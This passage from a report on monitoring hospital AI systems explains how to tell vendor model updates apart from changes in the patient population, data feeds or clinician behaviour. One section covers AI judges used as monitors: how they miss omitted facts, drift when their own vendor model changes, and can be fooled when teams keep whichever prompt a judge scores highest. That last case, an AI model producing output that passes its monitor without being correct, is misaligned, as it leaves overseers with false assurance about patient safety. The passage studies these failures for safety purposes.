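| Hierarchical decomposition | The same, down to single variables | For both populations | Every kind of current patient must also occur among the old ones | Text needs a numerical summary or extracted concepts |
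| TRACE | How much replacing a model can change the error on old patients | For both models' training and validation data | Not required, but the limit grows as the populations move apart | Covariate shift only; needs the models' gradients |

A hospital can't calculate TRACE for a vendor-hosted model because the hospital has neither the training data nor the gradients (how the error responds to small changes in the input). The result also wouldn't help much with the blood-thinner system, because an upper limit on the size of a change doesn't show its direction, and the harm is to current patients. With a labelled reference set, the hospital can measure the change on past patients directly.

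DISDE and the hierarchical decomposition are more useful, but both need adapting for free text. The usual approach is to turn each note into an embedding or a short list of concepts. If the embedding or list leaves out something that affects the right answer, such as a drug's dose, a change in doses will look like a concept shift. Both methods also work with errors that can be averaged over patients, such as wrong answers or the Brier score, so they don't directly explain a change in AUROC or in the calibration intercept.

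### When the old version is unavailable and the logs don't help

A hospital with no shadow run, stored inputs or useful logs has to rely on weaker evidence, starting with timing. If errors jump on the day of a vendor update, the update is an obvious possible cause, but changes to laboratory codes and note templates also take effect overnight. If a hospital makes 20 such changes a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls within three days of a given vendor update is about 32%. Timing is also little help when a vendor moves customers to a new version gradually.

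Another hospital can serve as a comparison if it still uses the old version. Suppose its error rate rose from 8% to 11% while the first hospital's rose from 8% to 14%. If both populations changed in the same way, the update accounts for the extra 3 points. But if only the first hospital took over a clinic, and the second's error rate rose only to 9%, the same subtraction would give 5 points and overstate the update's effect. The two hospitals also need the same prompts, thresholds and record formats, which is hard to achieve. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, customers on Google's cloud were almost unaffected, so a hospital using Google's cloud might have served as a comparison for one that used Anthropic's own service.

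A staggered rollout is better because it compares departments within one hospital. If departments switch to the new version in a random order, those still waiting show what would have happened without the update. If errors rise in each department after it switches, a change in patients is unlikely to explain the rise. This works only if the hospital controls the date of the update, which it often doesn't when the model is part of a product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends limited rollouts with stopping rules set in advance for features that directly influence what users do.

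The system's accuracy on some tasks should not change when the patient population does. If the new clinic treats mostly heart disease, for example, the system should still read the dates of birth of the hospital's other patients as accurately as before. A decline there would suggest a vendor change or a fault in the records. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. Stable accuracy on dates of birth doesn't rule out a vendor change, because an update can make answers about blood thinners worse without affecting dates of birth.

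Clinicians' reactions are even harder to interpret. Stanford tracks how often clinicians disagree with an automation's recommendation, and Keyes said that a rising rate could mean that documentation had changed or that the prompt needed adjusting. A model update could also cause the rise. His team also compares the rates of unsupported statements for the different models behind ChatEHR, and it recommended replacing GPT-4o mini because its rate was much higher than the others'. But Shah and colleagues explain that ChatEHR chooses a model partly by the length of the record, so some models may have been given more difficult cases. Sending the same records to every model would show whether their rates still differ.

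### When the causes cannot be separated

Even a well-prepared hospital can't always tell a vendor change from a population change. If the patients and the model change in the same week and the vendor withdraws the old version at once, the hospital has no data on how that version would have performed on the new patients. Reweighting earlier data can't fill this gap if the new patients are unlike any before, or if the meaning of the inputs has also changed.

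The comparison also fails if the hospital doesn't know which version gave which answer. If the vendor splits requests between two versions, every error rate the hospital measures is an average of the two versions' rates, weighted in unknown proportions.

If staff can't feed stored cases to a product, the hospital could keep a few invented patients in the records system, with charts that never change, and have the product summarise them regularly. Differences between the summaries could reveal a vendor change, but the hospital can't estimate the error rate for real patients from a few invented charts.

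The hardest case is when the system writes part of its own future input, as when a vendor's model reads records that contain notes by the same vendor's AI scribe. The population of records then depends on the version in use, so let $P^{g}$ be the population when version $g$ writes the notes. The hospital sees $R(f_0,P^{f_0})$ before the update and $R(f_1,P^{f_1})$ afterwards. A shadow run of the old version after the update gives $R(f_0,P^{f_1})$, which is how well the old version reads the new version's notes. It doesn't show what would have happened if the hospital had kept the old version.

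Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe whose note omits a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Suppose the old version would have recorded the instruction and the new one doesn't. At the next visit, both versions read a record without the instruction, so both omit it from their summaries. The shadow run shows no difference, even though the update caused the omission. A rerun on notes from before the update wouldn't show one either, because those notes contain the instruction.

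To separate the effects, the hospital needs a source that neither version wrote. If it keeps recordings of some visits, both versions can draft notes from the same conversation, and clinicians can compare the drafts with what people said. Alternatively, it can randomly assign each patient to one version or the other for several months, so that each version reads the notes it wrote itself. This design measures the whole effect of the update, including errors that build up from one visit to the next, but the vendor has to keep both versions running throughout.

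## When outcomes, AI judges and clinicians change too

Comparing old and new systems on old and new patients works only if all four error rates count errors the same way. Hospitals identify errors from recorded outcomes, another AI model's verdicts or clinicians' corrections. All of these can change while the model and the mix of patients stay the same, and sometimes the monitored system itself causes the change.

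### Predictions that prevent their own outcomes

So far in the readmission example, the nurses' calls have not affected who comes back. Suppose instead that a call and an early clinic visit prevent half of the readmissions that would otherwise happen. The system correctly predicts what would happen without a call, and the nurses call the 400 patients in the top two bands, 200 in each.

| Band | Predicted risk | Readmitted without calls | Readmitted with calls | Prediction after a new intercept | Prediction after refitting |
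|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8 | 8 | 2.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 16 | 16 | 4.8% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 24 | 24 | 7.4% | 12% |
| 4 | 22% | 44 | 22 | 14.2% | 11% |
| 5 | 34% | 68 | 34 | 23.2% | 17% |
| All | 16% | 160 | 104 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The calls prevent 56 readmissions a month, but they make the system look worse. It predicted 160 readmissions and the hospital sees 104, so the O:E ratio falls to 0.65. The AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.62. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that putting a model into use can invalidate its predictions in this way.

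Updating the model would now harm patients. With a new intercept, band 4's predicted risk drops below the 20% threshold, the nurses stop calling those patients, and 22 more of them are readmitted each month. Refitting is worse because every prediction falls below 20%, so the nurses call nobody and all 56 readmissions return. The next refit uses data from months without calls, so it restores the original predictions and the cycle starts again.

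Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out when this happens. The first model estimates $E[Y\mid X]$. A model fitted after deployment estimates

$$E[Y\mid X,\ \text{do}(\rho_0)]$$

where $\text{do}(\rho_0)$ means calculating the first model's score and giving it to clinicians. If higher scores lead to stronger interventions, a high score in one round produces a low score in the next. When clinicians respond mildly, the scores settle down. When they respond strongly, the scores can swing between two values forever. Even a settled score can mislead, because it gives the risk of a patient who receives the help that the score triggers. Liley and colleagues compare this to influenza vaccination, which can lower the risk of influenza so much that vaccination starts to look unnecessary.

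van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a related result. If a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients for whom it makes no difference. The proof assumes that nothing else changed. At a real hospital, sicker patients could offset the benefit of the calls and make the predictions look right again.

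They also show that a model can discriminate well even when using it harms patients. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with those tumours, who were already predicted to die earlier, lose a treatment that would have helped them and die even sooner, so the model's AUROC rises.

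*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023) reports the largest test of these effects, a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The simulation varied how often clinicians followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. A mortality model built after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. No method of updating worked in every scenario.

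Evidence from real deployments is scarcer, because hospitals rarely know what would have happened without the model. The distortion depends on how well the intervention works. If calls prevented only 5% of readmissions, the O:E ratio would be 0.97, and few monitors would detect the difference.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

The hospital can start by checking the patients below the 20% threshold. In bands 1 to 3, the system predicted 48 readmissions and 48 happened. If the shortfall starts exactly at 20%, the calls are the most likely explanation, because a vendor's update that changed everyone's predicted risk would affect the low bands too. The hospital can't tell from this check whether the predictions above 20% are still right.

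To learn that, the hospital could withhold the alerts for a random group of patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data on care that no model has influenced. Withholding alerts for 10% of discharges would give the hospital 1,000 such patients in ten months, enough to estimate a new intercept, but it would cause 56 readmissions that calls could have prevented. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once the hospital knows that calls work, but easier if the benefit is uncertain, or if the nurses can't call everyone and the hospital picks at random whom they call.

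The hospital could also record who got a call and model the call's effect. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* explains that researchers would ideally build and test prognostic models on untreated patients, but when they have none, they must estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment. With this approach, no patient has to go without a call, but treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics must be otherwise alike. If the nurses reach everyone above 20%, the hospital has no untreated high-risk patients to learn from. If they fail to reach some, those patients may be sicker than the rest or live alone.

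van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and others not. This directly measures whether patients do better, which calibration can't show, but it needs many patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treated 9,691 patients with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with advice and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial could not rule out either a useful benefit or none. Detecting a modest effect on rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients. A vendor could easily update its model before such a large trial finished.

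All of these methods require knowing whose care the model influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Dr. Vaid, who co-wrote the simulation study, recommends that health systems track this. For the readmission system, the hospital would store each score with the model version and record whether a nurse saw the score and whether the patient got a call.

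### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes that become known at different times can also make a good system look bad. A readmission appears in the records on the day it happens, but the hospital has to wait 30 days to know that a patient was not readmitted. If software adds each patient to a chart as soon as the outcome is known, every completed case for the new version is a readmission for the first month after a vendor update. To avoid this, the hospital should group patients by discharge date and add each group to the chart only after 30 days have passed for everyone in it.

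Some outcomes are missing from a hospital's records. If a new hospital opens nearby and takes one in five readmissions, the first hospital's ratio of observed to expected readmissions (O:E) falls from 1 to 0.8, although the patients and predictions are the same. A patient who dies at home also counts as "not readmitted".

Missing outcomes matter even more when they are more common in one group. The Kenyan trial lost track of 61 patients in the group with AI advice and 29 in the other. These 90 patients were under 1% of the total, but the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, so a high failure rate among the missing patients could have changed the result.

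### What AI judges miss

Free text has no recorded outcome, and there is too much of it for clinicians to check. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Hospitals and vendors therefore use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria.

Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that such judges detect missing facts little better than chance. Their evidence comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from some clinical notes and added or altered one in others. They then gave eight versions of a judge the transcript of the consultation and either the flawed note or the intact one. With ties counted as half and chance at 50%, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but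 only 50% to 63% when one was missing.

In practice, a judge gets only one version of a note. Of the eight judge designs that gave numerical scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of intact notes. If a scribe update doubled the share of notes with a missing fact from 10% to 20%, this judge would flag 6.9% of all notes instead of 6.7%, and a monitor based on it would miss the change.

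Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. One version flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of intact notes. With that judge, the same scribe update would raise the share of notes flagged from 9.3% to 12.3%, which a monitor could detect. The judge still misses most omissions, however. The original eight designs also ran without extended reasoning. A judge from another model family did better with the ordinary instructions, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of intact notes.

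A judge's instructions can affect an error rate more than the notes do. In a separate audit, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI to list possible errors. They then ran the same judge model twice on the same evidence for a sample of 1,295 of these. The judge confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. With the strict instruction and a judge from another model family, that share was 54.8%.

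Neither instruction gives the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 33 of the confirmed errors and 13 of those that the strict process had rejected despite rating them important. They upheld 32 of the confirmed errors and considered all 13 rejected ones genuine. The strict process therefore seems to find real errors but miss others, though 13 cases are too few to estimate how many.

AI judges can also choose the wrong system. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models as judges of German hospital texts. A judge used in place of the expert panel reversed which text was preferred in 41.7% of comparisons and missed 10.2% of clinical errors. Individual judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts.

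When a team keeps whichever prompt an AI judge scores highest, it also selects for errors that the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a prompt that, according to one judge, cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points. According to a judge from another model family, the reduction was 13.1 points. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

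### When the judge's own model changes

Judges are often vendor-hosted models too, so they can change without notice. Let $e$ be the share of notes that really contain an error, $s$ the share of those notes that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of good notes that it flags by mistake. The hospital sees only the total share flagged:

$$q=s\,e+f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose 10% of a scribe's notes contain an error. A judge with $s=60\%$ and $f=5\%$ flags 10.5% of all notes. The vendor then updates the judge, raising $s$ to 80% and $f$ to 10%. The judge now flags 17% of notes, although the scribe has not changed. If the hospital doesn't know about the update, it will conclude that the scribe's error rate has more than doubled, to about 22%.

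A newer AI judge may be no more accurate than the one it replaces. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of MiniMax models as judges of non-clinical text and found no significant gain in accuracy from one release to the next. Using several verdicts helped little, because the errors tended to repeat. For one small model, asking for five verdicts instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

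*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting judge changes with "anchors", a fixed set of texts that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores them. A change in the clinical system can't affect these texts, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. The method runs one betting monitor on the anchor scores and another on the live scores. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the live monitor does, or within a set period afterwards.

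Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries of online posts. To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. The new judge gave slightly higher scores, which can hide a real decline in the system.

The anchors also have to trigger an alarm soon enough. In another test on the chatbot answers, with a simulated harsher judge, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored them a quarter as often. The live scores usually triggered an alarm long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the system. When both the judge and the system change, the method identifies only the judge change, so the hospital still has to check the system.

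Fixed anchor cases show how the judge grades those cases, but not how well it grades current notes. If a scribe update produces longer notes with subtler errors, the judge may miss more of them while its scores on the anchors stay the same. Fox and colleagues found that none of the cut-off scores they set on their test notes carried over to notes from commercial scribes. Clinicians' standards can also change, making the anchors' old scores outdated.

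Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend pairing fixed cases with clinician review of fresh ones. The fresh sample has to include notes that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody can estimate $s$. With new estimates of $s$ and $f$, the hospital can correct the judge's figure:

$$e=\frac{q-f}{s-f}=\frac{17\%-10\%}{80\%-10\%}=10\%$$

The scribe's error rate has not changed. This correction is unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because a small error in either one changes the result a lot. The two are close for judges that look for missing facts.

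They also suggest running a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with the judge. The raw agreement rate can be misleading when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all 5 and wrongly flags 5 safe notes still agrees with clinicians on 90.

### What clinicians' edits and agreement measure

Clinicians edit drafts and accept or reject recommendations as part of their work, so collecting these signals takes almost no extra work. But the signals depend on the clinicians as well as the system. Keyes says that clinicians learn to ignore predictive models unless they are highly accurate, but are eager to read a language model's recommendation and its reasons. A new version that writes more persuasive reasons could therefore raise agreement without being right more often.

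Disagreement doesn't prove a system is wrong either. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the language model had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Using full agreement to measure accuracy would have badly underrated this system.

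Automation bias is the opposite error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers planted. Physicians may miss just as many errors in messages written by people, so the second study doesn't show that they missed these because AI wrote the drafts.

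An edit rate depends on both how often the drafts are wrong and how often clinicians notice. In an invented example, clinicians correct a serious error in 4% of an AI scribe's drafts in January and in 2% in June.

| | Drafts with a serious error | Share of errors that clinicians correct | Drafts corrected | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12% | One in three | 4% | 8% |
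| June, if the scribe has improved | 6% | One in three | 2% | 4% |
| June, if clinicians read less carefully | 12% | One in six | 2% | 10% |

The edit rate is the same in both June scenarios, but compared with January, the signed notes are safer in one and more dangerous in the other. Tiredness, a busier clinic or months of mostly good drafts could make clinicians less careful. Edits can also rise for good reasons, as may have happened at UCSF, where rheumatologists corrected more diagnostic details after an update tidied the drafts.

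A blinded review of randomly chosen drafts can show whether the scribe has improved. The hospital draws 400 drafts at random from June, and clinicians who did not sign those notes compare them with recordings of the visits. The reviewers don't see the signing clinician's edits, the AI judge's verdict or which version of the scribe wrote the draft, because any of these could influence them. They should find errors in about 24 drafts if the scribe has improved and about 48 if it hasn't, and sampling variation is unlikely to obscure that difference.

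The reviewers' standards may also have changed since January. The hospital can control for this by mixing in 400 stored drafts from January in random order, so that a stricter or more lenient reviewer affects both months alike. The hospital then compares the errors the reviewers found with the signed notes to see what share the original clinicians corrected. That share measures how carefully the clinicians read the drafts, separately from the scribe's accuracy.

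At ten minutes a draft, reviewing all 800 would take about 130 hours, so a hospital could do this only occasionally or for its riskiest systems. Reviewers also disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. The hospital should therefore agree on a written definition of a serious error before the review begins, and have two clinicians independently review some of the same drafts.

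## How a hospital should respond to each cause

When errors rise, a hospital has to protect patients at once by suspending the system, adding human review or returning to an earlier version. This containment can start before anyone knows the cause. A lasting correction, such as a new intercept or a repaired data feed, should wait until the cause is known, because the right remedy for one cause can do harm if the real cause is another.

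### Containment

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, so that a bad enough result triggers an investigation, a supervised update or, if patients are at risk, a temporary suspension.

Suspending a faulty system can do more harm than leaving it running. In the readmission example, the original system led to 400 calls a month, which prevented 56 readmissions. After the vendor's update halved the predicted odds, nurses called only the 200 patients in the top band and prevented 34 readmissions, but they would have prevented none if the hospital had suspended the system without a replacement.

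A better first step is to ignore the 20% threshold temporarily and call the 400 patients with the highest scores. The update did not change the order of the scores, so this restores all 56. If readmissions had really become rarer, the hospital would lose only some of the nurses' time. The rule fails if the fault has scrambled the order, so staff should check a few charts from the top and bottom of the list.

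Suspending a tool makes more sense when its output can mislead people and they can work without it. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alert in 2020. Clinicians can write their own notes if an AI scribe starts leaving out instructions.

Extra review protects patients only if reviewers find the errors. In the study of AI-drafted messages, physicians caught at most a third of the planted errors, so asking clinicians to read more carefully is weak protection. Giving them the source record and a short list of errors to look for would probably work better.

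Returning to an earlier version means restoring everything that was used with it, including the prompt, the threshold and any correction to the probabilities. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a rollback plan, a named approver and a record of versions.

A hospital can go back to a vendor's old model only while the vendor still serves it, whereas it can rebuild a regression formula years later from the coefficients in a paper. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing an AI system, including when technical support ends, for instance because the company has failed. A hospital needs the same kind of plan for when a vendor withdraws a model version. For readmissions, the fallback could be another vendor's model that has passed the same tests, a simple formula that the hospital runs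 itself, or a list that ward nurses draw up. The hospital should try out the fallback before the old version's end date.

### Matching the response to the cause

Most published advice lists responses without linking them to causes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, for example, recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system according to the level of risk. Risk is a good guide to how fast a hospital should act, but which response will work depends on the cause. The table therefore mostly synthesizes evidence from earlier sections. A dagger (†) marks steps that a published source recommends or that did well in a published test.

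| Cause | First protective step | Lasting remedy | Evidence before normal use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Act on the highest scores, up to staff capacity | New intercept† | Good calibration in patients whose data did not set the intercept | Clinical lead |
| Covariate shift | Extra checks on the unfamiliar patients | None if calibration holds†; otherwise revise the system for those patients | Acceptable error rate in the new group on its own | Clinical lead |
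| Concept shift | Stop relying on the output for the affected patients | Revise the affected part, or refit† | Good calibration in affected and unaffected patients separately | Clinical lead, with the safety committee |
| Data-feed or coding change | Withhold outputs that depend on the faulty input | Repair the feed† | New extracts match stored copies, and the same patients get the same outputs | IT lead |
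| Vendor change | Return to the earlier version, or add review | Revalidate†, then set a new correction and threshold | Tests on both stored and current patients | Safety committee |
| Both together | Use whichever version does better on current patients | Choose a version, then correct it for the new population | The chosen version's error rate on current patients, by type of patient | Safety committee |
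| Cause unknown | Limit use to what staff can check; suspend if patients are at risk† | Keep investigating until a set date, then revalidate as a new system or retire it | Full validation on current patients, then closer monitoring | Safety committee |

The remedies in the first three rows largely follow Davis's simulations of each kind of shift. If readmissions fall, the hospital should check that its calls did not cause the fall before it lowers the intercept. It can do this by looking at the predictions for patients whom nobody calls.

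After a covariate shift, a hospital may need to give its staff more help rather than repair the system. For example, if it takes over a clinic with sicker patients, more people will cross the system's threshold, and the hospital may need to add a nurse.

A concept shift can also be temporary. At Mount Sinai, Noori and colleagues found that the rate of missed appointments was 5.5 percentage points higher on days with severe weather, and the AUROC of the model that predicts missed appointments fell by as much as 0.084. An intercept estimated during a stormy month would be too high for the next calm month. A rule for storm days, such as calling more patients to confirm their appointments, would address the problem without changing the model.

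When a data feed breaks, a missing score is safer than a falsely low one, like those the Bern model gave when laboratory results were out of date. Until the feed works again, the software could show "no current score" for the affected patients. Recalibrating the model would spread the error to every patient, as the case of the missing troponin results at the Mayo Clinic showed.

### Why a vendor change needs a new validation

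A hospital's validation results apply directly only to the version it tested, even if an updated version keeps the same name. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends assessing the impact of each model or software change and, where warranted, revalidating the system before it goes back into use.

The correction has to be new as well, because it was the gap between the patients' true log odds and the old model's. Estimating it again takes about two months in the readmission example, one to discharge 1,000 patients and another to see who returns. A stopgap is available sooner. The hospital reruns last month's stored notes on the new version, $f_B$, and compares the results with the logged outputs of the old one, $f_A$:

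$$a_B=a_A+\text{average of}\left[\text{logit}\,f_A(x)-\text{logit}\,f_B(x)\right]$$

Here $a_A$ is the old correction and $a_B$ is the provisional new one. For the update that halved the odds, $a_A$ is 0 and the average difference is 0.69, so the hospital adds 0.69 to the new log odds. In the other example, the old correction is −0.606 and the new version is already well calibrated. The average difference is 0.606, so $a_B$ is 0 and the hospital should remove the old correction.

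This stopgap follows from the definition of the correction and is not an established clinical method. It assumes that the old correction was still right and that the two versions differ by about the same amount for all kinds of patients. It also carries over any calibration error the old system had, so the hospital still needs to check it against patient outcomes.

If both the model and the patients have changed, the hospital should choose a model version before correcting for the new patients, because a correction estimated on one version has to be redone if the hospital switches to another. In the blood-thinner example, the hospital would go back to the old version and then work on the long records.

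An investigation with no end date can leave a doubtful system in use for years. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* proposes "sunset" clauses for changing systems that nobody can monitor. Under these clauses, permission to use a system expires unless it passes validation again. A hospital that can't find the cause of a decline could apply the same rule.

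The hospital's own repairs can fail too. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) recommends that engineering changes pass controlled experiments before they go live. A new prompt, for example, could be tested in a shadow run, then used on one ward, then everywhere.

### Who decides

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government survey report, found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI held more than one group accountable for evaluating it. Hospitals most often named a special committee (66%) or department leaders (60%), while 41% named IT staff. Sharing accountability brings in more expertise, but each group may assume that another is monitoring the AI. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an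 interview study, found that institutions generally gave monitoring little emphasis and mostly improvised their methods.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes organisations that assign each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board. The society's escalation sequence is to pause, recalibrate and then retire the model, with no step for finding the cause. A hospital that followed it literally would recalibrate the model to compensate for a broken laboratory feed instead of repairing the feed.

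One named person on duty should be able to contain a problem without calling a meeting, but a return to normal use should require the clinical lead's agreement and the evidence in the table. The vendor can supply test results but should not decide when normal use resumes, because it doesn't know how the system performs on the hospital's current patients. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and hospitals responsible for checking safety in clinical work. That division leaves no independent check on updates if the hospital also relies on the developer to notice when its own update has made answers worse.

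### Stanford's monitoring framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that ties each measurement to an action. The framework covers system integrity (whether the software runs and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it), performance (whether the output stays accurate as care and data change) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). Each AI system has a monitoring plan that specifies the metrics, when people review them, who is responsible for acting on a change and what that person should do. The framework applies to both traditional prediction models and generative AI.

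Shah and colleagues report integrity and performance metrics for Stanford's automations. For integrity, the team counts records processed, errors and timeouts, and measures response times. It found few errors across more than 7,500 jobs. For performance, it records how often clinicians agree with a recommendation, which was 81% for hospice care and 77.9% for surgical patients who might need a medical doctor's help. The target for an automation that looks for surgical infections is only 10%, because the team designed it to flag many patients and miss few. A single alarm level would therefore not suit every system.

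The impact figures show that an accurate recommendation can have little effect. Of the patients whom the hospice automation flagged and clinicians confirmed, 20% got a referral to inpatient hospice care. The service saw half of the confirmed patients flagged by the surgical automation. Some automations have no performance figure because they went live before the team consistently collected clinicians' feedback.

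The following invented plan applies Stanford's template to the readmission system.

| Part | Metric | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Discharges without a score | Daily | IT lead | Above 2%, give nurses the backup list and repair the feed |
| Performance | Outputs on stored notes | Weekly | Data scientist | If they change, treat it as a vendor change |
| Performance | CUSUM of observed and expected readmissions | Weekly | Data scientist | Above 4, call the 400 highest-scoring patients and look for the cause |
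| Impact | Flagged patients reached within two days | Monthly | Nurse manager | Below 80%, add staff or raise the threshold |

### Stanford's case for dropping a model

Stanford also uses monthly estimates of unsupported claims to choose between models. The recommendation to retire GPT-4o mini came from the August 2025 report, which Keyes said compared three of the models behind ChatEHR.

This was quick and easy because ChatEHR can send requests to several models. The team didn't need to know why GPT-4o mini did worse, beyond ruling out harder records as the cause.

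The published totals don't show whether the change helped. In July, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each. Between September and December, after ChatEHR opened to all physicians, 719 summaries averaged 2.33. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the users had also changed.

### Shared event logs

None of these responses is possible if the hospital can't reconstruct what the system did. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a common format for recording each use of a medical AI model. They modelled it on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to record events. Each record has nine fields:

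- a header with the time and an event number
- the model and its version
- the user or software that called it
- the patient or other subject of the output
- the inputs, including any prompt
- internal material, such as retrieved text
- the output that people see
- the outcome, when known
- feedback from users

The software creates the record when it calls the model and adds the outcome later, so failed calls are recorded too. The four pilots ranged in size from 3,406 records on 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City to 2.9 million records on missed appointments in New York.

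The hospital in Bern found from its logs that 16.5% of the organ-failure model's alarms came in the first hour after admission to intensive care, when doctors were already at the bedside, so it stopped sending alerts during that hour.

The San Diego logs recorded a language model's repeated answers to questions about sepsis care. Answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. A hospital needs baselines like these to judge whether an answer that changes after an update is unusual.

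MedLog can't always separate the causes, because its version field holds whatever name the vendor supplies. If the vendor changes the model but keeps the name, the field won't show the change. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping fuller records after major updates, but a hospital can do that only if it knows about the update. It could instead start keeping fuller records when a repeated test raises an alarm.

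A record can point to patient data instead of copying it, which saves space and protects privacy. The Bern pilot did this. But if someone later edits the chart, the pointer no longer leads to the data the model read. A hospital should therefore keep full copies of the data for the cases in its reference set.

A single hospital can start using MedLog by adding it to the software that passes requests to the model. A minimal version needs to record only the header, the model and the output, and it can store records on a device until a network connection returns. Comparing hospitals would still require vendors and health systems to agree on shared interfaces, although the proposal's co-authors include employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

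### What monitoring costs

Computing costs less than the staff time needed to check the models. Stanford spends about $1,500 a month on language models for ChatEHR's chat interface. In Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, Stanford's Nigam Shah said that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At that pace, a vendor could withdraw a model before the audit ended.

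Clinicians' time is the largest cost of comparing two versions of a model. Shah and colleagues value a physician's hour at $120. In the earlier shadow run, the two versions disagreed on 90 of 1,000 patients. At ten minutes a chart, checking those 90 takes 15 hours and costs $1,800. Comparing the versions on separate groups of 1,000 patients means checking 2,000 charts, which takes 333 hours and costs $40,000. Running both versions on the same patients therefore saves a hospital far more than the extra computing costs.

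The time spent on checks grows with the number of systems. The hourly tests of commercial endpoints found about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a hospital with 20 vendor-hosted systems would face about 17 changes a year, or one every three weeks. Checking disagreements would take about 260 hours a year, and checking separate groups would take about 5,700, which is nearly three full-time jobs. Most of the changes in those tests affected models with openly published weights, so a hospital's own rate could be quite different.

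Keyes addresses the cost of labelling by collecting clinicians' judgements as part of their normal work. This works well for referrals that a clinician has to approve anyway, but less well for open-ended questions, because only about 5% of ChatEHR's chat users give feedback.

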